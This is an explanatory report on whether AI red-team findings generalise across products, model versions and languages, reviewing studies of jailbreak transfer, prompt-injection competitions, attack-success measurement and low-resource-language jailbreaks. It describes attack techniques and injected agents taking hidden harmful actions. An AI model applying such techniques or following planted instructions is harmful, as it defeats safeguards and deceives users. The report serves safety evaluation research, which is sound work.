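# Whether an AI model failure found in one setting predicts failures in others

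## What a red-team finding says, and what it would mean for it to hold elsewhere

Red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it behave badly. Suppose a tester does this to an English-language chatbot and, after some rewording, gets it to explain how to misuse a common medicine. A hospital gives its nurses a Swahili-language assistant built on the same language model, but the tester has never used that assistant. The hospital would like to know whether it has a problem. Being told that "the model failed a safety test" helps it little, because that leaves out nearly everything the tester did.

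The term "red team" comes from the military. By the 1960s the US armed forces were using it for the side that stood in for the Soviet Union, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". That definition leaves much unspecified, and the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined differed in their purpose, in what was tested, and in who did the testing and with what resources. Some testers under time pressure kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce.

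The chatbot tester used a jailbreak, an input written by the user to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection targets AI agents, which are models that can act, for instance by searching records or sending messages. The attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material the agent will read, to make it act against the user's wishes. If the hospital's assistant reads referral letters, an attacker can hide instructions in one. A chatbot that reads only what its user types can't be attacked this way, so testing it could not have revealed the weakness.

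That difference lies in the product, not the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues propose that a model consists of its architecture and its weights, the numbers set by training, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. This distinction mattered in a Chinese case over the app AlienChat, where the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because the parts they had added drew out the behaviour. Engineers call the software and instructions around a model its harness. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson found that one harness raised GPT-5.2's harmful compliance from 2% to 72% on the same chemistry requests. The harness is part of the setting, which means everything around the weights that a test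 or use fixes: language, instructions, tools, users and purpose. The chatbot and the hospital assistant have the same weights but very different settings.

### Why an attack success rate does not belong to the model alone

Testers usually summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that they judge to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that this rate depends on the model, the method of attack, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

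The choice of evaluator alone can change the measured success rate of an attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on identical outputs. On the same 520 answers from Llama-3, one evaluator classified 1.9% as successful attacks and another 7.7%, while a single human annotator classified 5.0% as successful. The evaluator with the lower rate missed 16 of the annotator's 26 successes, nearly all of them answers to misinformation requests. The other flagged 32 refusals as successes, mostly in response to requests for help with bombs or other weapons. The two evaluators also gave opposite results on whether Llama-2 or Llama-3 was more vulnerable, but only one of the two differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the annotator's labels showed little difference between the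 models.

Results also depend on what the tester is told. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, kept the attacking model and its method fixed and varied only the instructions, over 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found a larger effect with an automated tester that invents scenarios for a target model. In one pairing, the same target's average score for reward hacking (here, cheating on impossible coding tasks) rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale once the tester could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Giving the tester only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase.

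So when can anyone compare two rates? Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, start from the threat model, which for them has three parts:

- a success criterion, which fixes what counts as a bad response;
- a distribution of harmful goals, which fixes what attackers are after and how often;
- the test conditions, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and resources.

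These, together with a rule for adding up attempts, define an underlying probability of success, which a measured rate estimates. Comparing two measured rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each test measures its own probability properly ("measurement validity").

Researchers do break the first condition, obvious as it sounds. An earlier study reported 89% success for one attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival, but it picked the most promising of 392 sampled answers to each request for the first attack and looked at a single answer for the second. If a request draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. When they sampled 50 answers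 per request from a smaller Llama 2 model, at a setting that made its output very random, 83% of the requests succeeded without a jailbreak.

Two systems with the same true failure rate can get different measured rates if the judge makes different errors on each. Suppose both systems give in to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one system the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so it reports a failure rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. On the other it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 46%. The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point gap. This is a concern for the hospital because a judge developed on English text may well make different mistakes in Swahili.

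The requests can also represent the goals poorly. One study filed ten prompts under banned political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

These problems don't affect red teaming as an existence proof. A transcript of a harmful answer shows that the chatbot can produce that answer, however the failure rate is calculated. The problems arise when people use the finding to estimate how often the failure occurs, make comparisons, or predict whether it will occur in other settings.

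### Four meanings of "the failure carries over"

Whether a red-team finding holds elsewhere is a question of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds for people, tasks and settings outside the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as informative about one specific configuration, not about AI in general. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) recounts a medical case in which a result was applied too widely. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for them, but the devices showed dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

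How far a red-team finding has to generalise depends on the claim it is used to support. A transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can give a particular answer in English. The broader claim that the model is unsafe has to hold when the language, instructions and users change. Between these two are claims that a failure "transfers" or "carries over", which can mean at least four things.

| Claim | How the hospital could check it |
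|---|---|
| The same input works | Paste in the tester's English text unchanged |
| The same technique works | Apply the same trick afresh, in new words and in Swahili |
| The same weakness exists | Look for the cause of the failure, by whatever route reaches it |
| The failure rate is similar | Run a comparable set of requests and compare the shares that fail |

Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. Some invented cases make this easier to see.

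Suppose the tester used a role-play to stop the chatbot from refusing. The same text might work on the hospital's assistant only because its instructions tell it to answer every question about that medicine. The input would then work on both systems, but for different reasons. The role-play has no effect on the assistant's answer and fails on everything the assistant does refuse, so its overall failure rate could be far lower.

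Suppose the trick was to spread the request over several messages. It works on the chatbot because the model loses track of where the conversation is heading. The hospital's assistant tracks that well, but the trick still works there because a separate filter switches off the assistant's caution after the first approved message. Only the technique has carried over. The two failure rates are very different, and the tester's original English messages fail at the first step because the filter accepts only Swahili.

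A shared weakness can also go unnoticed. If safety training left a gap in the weights, both products inherit it. The hospital's filter may block both the tester's text and technique, keeping the failure rate near zero until somebody finds another way past the filter or an engineer removes it.

Similar failure rates are the weakest evidence of a common cause. Both products might fail on 5% of comparable requests, the chatbot because of role-play prompts and the assistant because it misreads Swahili drug names, so fixing one problem would not fix the other.

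Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A security team that blocks known attack texts needs the claim about the input, and a developer deciding whether to retrain needs the one about the weakness. The hospital needs the rate to estimate how many nurses will get a harmful answer.

### What it takes for one failure to predict another

Even when failures carry over from one setting to another, a failure in the first may not predict one in the second. Suppose the same 1,000 requests go to settings A and B, and 100 fail in A and 50 fail in B. Before looking at A, the chance that a given request fails in B is 5%. How much a failure in A changes that chance depends on how many requests fail in both settings.

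| Requests that fail in both | Chance of failing in B after a failure in A | Chance of failing in B after a pass in A |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 of 100 = 40% | 10 of 900 = 1.1% |
| 5 | 5 of 100 = 5% | 45 of 900 = 5% |

With an overlap of 40, a request that fails in A has a 40% chance of failing in B, eight times B's overall failure rate of 5%. With an overlap of 5, that chance is 5%, so a failure in A doesn't help predict a failure in B. The failure rates are the same in both rows, 10% in A and 5% in B, so you can't tell from the rates alone whether failures in one setting predict failures in the other. Finding out requires running the same requests in both settings and comparing the results request by request.

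Researchers call the 40% in the first row a transfer rate, meaning the share of attacks which worked on a source that also work on a target. It has to be compared with B's ordinary failure rate. If B failed on 400 of the 1,000 requests, we would expect a 40% transfer rate by chance, and the finding in A would again not help predict failures in B.

Research on whether different models make the same mistakes has had to account for this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so that they don't seem alike merely because both are usually right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For the 1,000 requests, the overlap expected by chance is 5 and the maximum is 50,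 so by this method an overlap of 40 scores (40 − 5) / (50 − 5), or about 0.78, and an overlap of 5 scores zero.

The two right-hand columns of the table correspond to two inferences: from a failure in one setting to a failure in another, and from a clean result (a test in which no failure was observed) in one setting to safety in another. They should be kept separate because one can be strong while the other is weak. Suppose that, of the same 1,000 requests, 10 fail in A and 100 fail in B, including all 10 that failed in A. A failure in A then raises the chance of a failure in B from 10% to 100%, while a pass in A lowers it only to 9.1%.

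The second inference also requires more of the test. For test results to support conclusions about deployment, Kaur requires enough trials to detect the problem, test inputs that resemble real use, and robustness beyond the particular test items. The second requirement is plainly hard to meet with an English test of a chatbot if the conclusion is about nurses writing in Swahili.

Gaikwad tested something close to the hospital's case by giving one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests in several languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili. The test was small, software translated the requests, and another model labelled the answers, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Because there were no English failures, the data cannot show whether an English failure predicts a Swahili one. They bear only on whether a safe answer in English predicts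 a safe one in Swahili, and all eight Swahili failures were on requests that the model had answered safely in English.

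## From one model or version to another

The supplier of the hospital's assistant may replace the model that the tester attacked with a newer version or another company's model, while keeping the language, instructions and users the same. The tester's finding may or may not apply to the new model.

In 2023, it seemed that attacks, at least, would easily work on other models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) automated the search for a string of characters that gets a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search needs the model's weights to work out which change of characters would make a harmful answer more likely. Zou and colleagues reported that the strings they found on open models worked for many different requests ("universal") and also on commercial models whose weights they could not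 see ("transferable").

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) disputed this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Across 13 open models, strings transferred inconsistently, and much depended on how developers had trained a model to refuse. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers resisted even strings that the search had fitted to them directly. Models trained only on examples of good answers refused many plainly worded harmful requests, but an attacker could easily get them to comply by adding a string. On these weaker models, most strings also worked for new requests in five other subject areas, so the claim that a string works on many requests held up better than the claim that it works on many models.

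More recent figures lie in between. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, the attack that transferred best did so about 43% of the time on average. Several attacks succeeded more often on the target models than on the models they came from, which can happen when the targets are easier to break.

### Similar models tend to fail on the same attacks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a measurable way to predict which attacks carry over from one model to another. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 1,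 for full help with the harmful request.

Angell and colleagues calculated two numbers from each prompt's ten scores. A prompt's strength is its average score, and its success is its highest. If one answer scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. They used strength on the source model to predict success on the target, where they counted a prompt as successful if its best score reached 0.5. Repeated sampling mattered because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1, so a test with a single answer could have recorded either a success or a failure.

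Next they measured how similar two models are internally. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity at the end of each one, four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activity. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Using only harmless prompts keeps the measure from picking up how each model refuses.

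For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) separates the prompts that succeeded on the other (the target) from those that failed. They used the usual measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful prompt ranked above every failed one. They calculated the AUROC in both directions for each pair and took the average.

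No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, where AUROC rose fairly steadily with similarity. Angell and colleagues think that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input. Two models that represent inputs in much the same way probably have much the same flaws, so an attack that exploits a flaw in one should also work on the other.

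The correlation alone doesn't show that similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer, so the researchers also tried to make pairs of models more alike. In each pair, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the other, the teacher, on 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing, and never used the teacher's responses to harmful requests. In one of the three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the student after training worked better on the teacher than those that were strong on the student before training. The teacher had not changed, so the student must have become a better predictor of the teacher's weaknesses. The experiment covered only three pairs and one training set-up, but it is better evidence of a cause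 than the correlation.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, started from the observation that jailbreaks often fail on a second model. They removed parts of a prompt one at a time and measured how much each removal changed how the model interpreted the prompt's intent. In one example, an optimised string accounted for 63% of the total effect on the source model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the words that revealed the harmful purpose accounted for 7% or 8% each. On the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the string's share fell to 35% and the share of those words nearly doubled. The larger model still detected the request's purpose and refused. Even on the source model, swapping the two halves of the string cut its share from 63% to 40%, which suggests that the attack depended on an exact sequence fitted to that model's weights.

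The two studies largely cover different kinds of attack. Angell and colleagues mostly used ready-made strategies that nobody had tuned to the 20 models, while Lin and colleagues examined attacks that a program had tuned to one model. It makes sense that tuned attacks transfer less well. Still, the Llama-2 example counts against any simple rule that related models share their failures, since the two models differ mainly in size. The wording of a tuned attack alone is a poor test for any other model, even a closely related one.

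### Attacks that beat the strongest model

Results on prompt injection show more clearly in which direction failures transfer between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by the company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 participants attacked 13 of the leading models of late 2025. Participants planted their attacks in emails, code files and web pages. An attack succeeded if the agent took a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, its final reply also gave the user no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

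The organisers then chose 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from.

| Model on which participants found the attacks | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% | At least 50% (rerun on its source) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% | Above 10% |
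| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Above 10% on every model except Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models | 0% |

An attack that beats a well-defended model will therefore often beat a weaker one, but success against a weak model is poor evidence that an attack will work on a strong one. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, and that weaker models are also vulnerable to simpler attacks.

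That explanation is plausible, but the figures could have other causes. Only 44 of the rerun attacks came from Opus 4.5, so a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, even if the attacks were independent. They probably weren't, because participants could take an idea that had worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which makes attacks look more transferable than they would otherwise be. The largest group of near-identical attacks contained 63, all from one participant, and between them they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

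The choice of scenarios may matter too. In the main rounds, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios but broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 scenarios were easy for any attacker, attacks that broke Opus 4.5 would work well on other models partly for that reason. A fairer comparison would use only scenarios in which both source models failed.

Attacks also sometimes failed on their own source models when the organisers reran them. On the Claude and GPT models, they worked again at least half of the time, but well short of always. If an attack works only half the time on the model where it was found, a 50% success rate on another model is not a drop. The organisers also ran each attack only once per model, and one failed rerun is weak evidence that an attack doesn't transfer.

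An earlier competition, held in 2025, showed the same pattern. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. When the organisers reran 4,700 of the attacks on 19 models, those that had beaten robust models again transferred best. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, also tended to fail on the same attacks. Gray Swan AI organised both competitions, so their results are not independent. But the 2025 competition included attacks that users typed directly as well as hidden instructions, so the pattern is less likely to be limited to one kind of attack.

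General ability was not a good guide to robustness in either competition. In 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against one and 4.8% against the other. Someone judging which way a finding is likely to carry over between two models needs to know how well each resists attacks, and can't infer that from a capability ranking.

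### What a new version inherits

A new version of a model usually has more in common with its predecessor than with another developer's model, but how much more depends on which of the two training stages the developer repeated. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text from a large collection. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. An update may repeat both stages or only post-training.

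Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models. They started with 75 models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 text collections. They made two versions of each using the same safety post-training, changing only the order of the examples. Every version answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. For each prompt, they recorded the share of a model's answers that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between models. A correlation of 1 means that two models' shares rise and fall together across prompts.

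| What differs between the two models | Correlation | An attack that works at least 90% of the time on one does so on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the post-training examples | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining run, on the same text | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Pretraining run and text | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Simply repeating pretraining caused most of the change, and using different text added only a little. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original random seed, so the starting weights and the order of the text were the same. Tiny differences in how the chips carried out the computation each time were enough to lower the correlation to 0.844. Changing the hardware and software had no detectable further effect.

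How useful a correlation of 0.811 is depends on what the evaluator wants to carry over to another model. The tenth of prompts that broke one model most often broke a separately pretrained one only about 7% less often, so a finding that a prompt works is fairly durable. A finding that one attack is the best is less durable. The strongest of 91 attack templates was still the strongest in 67% of model pairs after new post-training, but in only 27% after new pretraining. Where one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model, the order reversed 2% of the time after new post-training and 25% of the time after new pretraining.

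Some of the agreement between models arises regardless of shared ancestry, because certain templates are strong on nearly every model and nearly every model answers certain requests. When Chang and colleagues subtracted both effects for a subset of the prompts, the gap in correlation between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only the pretraining text grew from 0.210 to 0.525. These effects may also have raised some of the AUROC figures that Angell and colleagues found, especially for the dissimilar pairs that scored well.

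Overall failure rates behaved differently from the pattern across prompts. The choice of pretraining text accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed, with a wide margin of error (12% to 70%). Two models can therefore fail about equally often because they learned from the same text, but still fail on noticeably different prompts.

These models have at most a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the two rounds of post-training differed only in the order of the examples. A commercial update changes the examples themselves, so the 0.984 is best treated as an upper limit on what such an update would preserve.

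Released model generations differ in many ways at once. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models, then replayed the attacks collected from each generation on the other three. The fresh searches had success rates of 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% for Gemma 1 to 4, while replayed attacks succeeded between 1.4% and 7.9% of the time.

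A developer moving from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 who replayed the old attacks would have seen their success rate drop from about 20% to somewhere between 4.5% and 6.7%, suggesting a large improvement. Yet the fresh search showed that Gemma 3 was the easiest of the four models to break. Plain harmful requests, with no attack wrapped around them, would have given a better warning, since 11.3% succeeded on Gemma 3, compared with 5.2% on Gemma 2. On Gemma 3, the replayed attacks succeeded less often than the plain requests, although the two sets had different mixes of requests.

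Between 44% and 46% of the replayed attacks still got an answer from Gemma 3 instead of a refusal, but the judge considered most of the answers harmless. An earlier version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a success, and so reported far more transfer. Mitra ran only three searches per model, too few for statistical significance, though Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every one. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters across the generations, and nobody outside Google can say whether size or another change caused Gemma 3's worse results.

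Replayed attacks may also make new models look more robust than they are in the 2026 competition data. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the 2,679 attacks. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which participants had no chance to attack, failed on 16%. The collection included attacks that participants had found on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which biases the comparison against the older model. There were at most 369 of those, nine for each of 41 scenarios. Even if all of them had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed on 36% of the rest, so most of the improvement remains. The comparison doesn't measure how Gemini 3 Pro would do against people attacking it directly, and the Gemma 3 result is a reason for caution.

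### When the newer version is easier to break

Over long periods, models have become safer on at least some tests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found that newer ones tended to commit fewer violations. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model did better than every older one. Claude and GPT models improved consistently, while Gemini and Qwen models improved less consistently.

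Despite that trend, an individual update can still make a model behave worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product lines on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five lines and rose in four.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests, using two kinds of attack on all three. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the promising ones and rewrites them in response to the target's answers. In persuasion, the attacker model reframes the request only once. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

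| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The newest of the three models had the lowest overall rate of harmful responses. But Fable 5 returned an empty response to nearly half of the attempts, and an empty response can't be harmful. When the models did answer, tree search worked about as well against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from answering less often. With persuasion, however, the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is just as striking among answered attempts as it is overall.

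The three models also had largely different weak points. Opus 4.8 did worst on technical requests. Attacks on it succeeded 26.7% of the time for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for exploit development, while both Fable models were at or near zero on these subjects. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation (21.7%). A list of Opus 4.8's worst subjects would therefore have pointed testers of Fable 5.1 to the wrong ones.

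Franco changed the attacker between rounds. A version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while a similarly altered Qwen3.8-27B attacked Fable 5.1. If the second attacker was better, it would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is.

Franco gives three reasons to think that a stronger attacker can't explain everything. The two attackers are similar in size and origin. A stronger attacker should raise success under both kinds of attack by about the same factor, but success rose far more under persuasion. And success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker should not cause.

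The second and third reasons are weaker than they look. A persuasive prompt is tried only once, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while tree search lets a mediocre writer recover by trying again. A better attacker could therefore improve the results of persuasion much more than those of tree search. Franco's discussion also reports a gap of exactly zero between the two Fable models under tree search among answered attempts, but the study's own figures are 9.7% and 12.1%.

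As for child safety, Franco changed both the attacker and the model that scored answers during the tree search attack. The five judges saw only the answers that the scorer had flagged. They confirmed 94% of the flagged answers from Fable 5.1 and 60% of those from Fable 5, as one would expect if the new scorer was stricter. A stricter scorer would lower the measured rate whether or not the model had improved. Running the new attacker and scorer against Fable 5 would settle both questions, but Franco has not done it. Until somebody does, it is reasonable to think Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade than Fable 5, but not to trust the size of the difference.

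Studies of ordinary use avoid the problem because they have no attacker to change. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) examined the security of the code that models write for well-meaning programmers. It covered three successive versions of each of seven model families, 32 models in all counting the smaller variants. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 programming tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. The study judged the programs with tests rather than a language model. One set of tests checked whether a program worked, and another ran it on input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

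In every family, newer models wrote more programs that both worked and were secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues were most interested in the share of programs that worked but were insecure, since programmers are likely to keep those. Among the newest flagship models, this share ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's share barely changed across the three versions, because the proportion of its programs that worked rose from 69% to 94% and the proportion that both worked and were secure rose by about as much.

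Two individual weaknesses persisted in almost every model, including log injection, where a program copies outside text into its records without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Others became less common and then returned. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that lets attackers run their own commands, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started again. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, was less secure than its predecessor on most of the 16 worst weaknesses. Each weakness has fewer than four tasks on average, so a change in a single weakness may reflect different results on only a couple of tasks.

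In one case the researchers could see why newer models wrote less secure code. For a text-search task, earlier models had written a simple search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a more flexible one that accepts complex patterns, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that uses up the computer's resources. Tests of the earlier models could not have revealed this vulnerability, because those models never wrote that kind of code.

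### What to expect of the next version

Suppose the tester pastes the old role-play into an updated chatbot and gets a refusal. The developer may have removed the weakness, or the weakness may remain but the old wording no longer triggers it. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because in the Gemma results old attacks mostly failed even on the generation that was easiest to break. To tell which explanation is right, the tester has to write new attacks that use the same technique and see whether they fail too.

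If they do fail, the tester learns about that technique and that kind of harm, but not much about others. OpenAI's models stopped writing code with cross-site scripting flaws, a common web weakness, while their newest versions became worse at avoiding certain memory errors. Training that repairs one behaviour can leave another untouched or disturb it, and an evaluator without access to the developer's records cannot know which happened.

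A clean result on the old version deserves even less weight, particularly when it comes from a narrow set of attacks. Persuasion succeeded in 33 of 7,826 attempts against Fable 5, but it succeeded 597 times against Fable 5.1. A better attacker may account for a good part of the increase, but the old figure was still a bad forecast of the next round's results.

Regressions, like fixes, may not last into the next version. Gemma 4 was the hardest generation of its family to break, while the one just before it was the easiest. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder was clearly the least secure Qwen flagship on six of the 16 worst coding weaknesses, but the next version recovered on all six. An evaluator who found a bad problem in one version has good reason to look for it in the next, but shouldn't report it as present without checking.

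Predictions are much more reliable for weaknesses found in models from many separate developers than for weaknesses found in only one model. Log injection appeared in every model family, at every stage and in both large and small models, so the next model from any of these families probably has it too.

It would also help the hospital to know how its supplier's new version was made. If the developer repeated only the post-training, the testers' old list of working attacks is a good place to start, and the strongest attacks on it will probably still be among the strongest. If the developer pretrained the model again, many of the strong attacks should still work, but the best one has probably changed and the testers will have to search for it again.

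## From one language to another

The tester worked in English but the nurses write in Swahili, so the test results may not hold for them even if the supplier never changes the model. Researchers call Swahili a low-resource language because the web has relatively little Swahili text for a model to learn from. Developers have done most of their safety training and testing in English, and two studies in 2023 showed that this work carried over unevenly to other languages.

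### From GPT-4 to newer models

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back for human annotators. In English, GPT-4 helped with fewer than 1% of the requests. Later papers often cite the study's 79% success rate, which counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four low-resource languages. The rates for the individual languages were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani. In Hmong and Guarani, about two-thirds of the answers were neither harmful nor refusals. GPT-4 repeated phrases, identified the language, or misread the request, for instance by taking a computer "script" for a play.

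A failure in one low-resource language did little to predict whether the same request would fail in another. If the same requests had failed in every language, the combined rate would have been 53%, the rate for Zulu. If failures in the four languages had been unrelated, it would have been about 84%. The actual combined rate was 79%, much closer to the rate for unrelated failures.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, creating a test set called MultiJail. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, 3.6% on average in three high-resource languages and 10.2% in three low-resource ones. ChatGPT's rates were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%. Both models were about three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in a low-resource language as in a high-resource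 one. Here too the failures were scattered. At least two-thirds of the requests that GPT-4 answered unsafely in a low-resource language got an unsafe answer in only one of the three.

Plain translation works less well on newer commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sent 47 of the MultiJail requests to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with an 83% rate for ChatGPT in Swahili, taken from Deng and colleagues. That rate must come from a separate test in which Deng and colleagues added a known jailbreak to every request, since ChatGPT's average for plain requests in low-resource languages was only 14.9%, so the improvement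 is much smaller than the contrast implies.

Longer conversations still drew harmful answers from the same seven models, most often in English. The rate was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. The conversations came from a collection that had already succeeded in English, which biases the comparison towards a higher rate in English. The models also produced more gibberish in isiZulu and isiXhosa.

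When native speakers corrected the opening message and carried on the conversations themselves, success rose by about 12 points in both of those languages. Marx and Dunaiski credit better translation. But success also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, so much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies. The native speakers also tested only three of the seven models.

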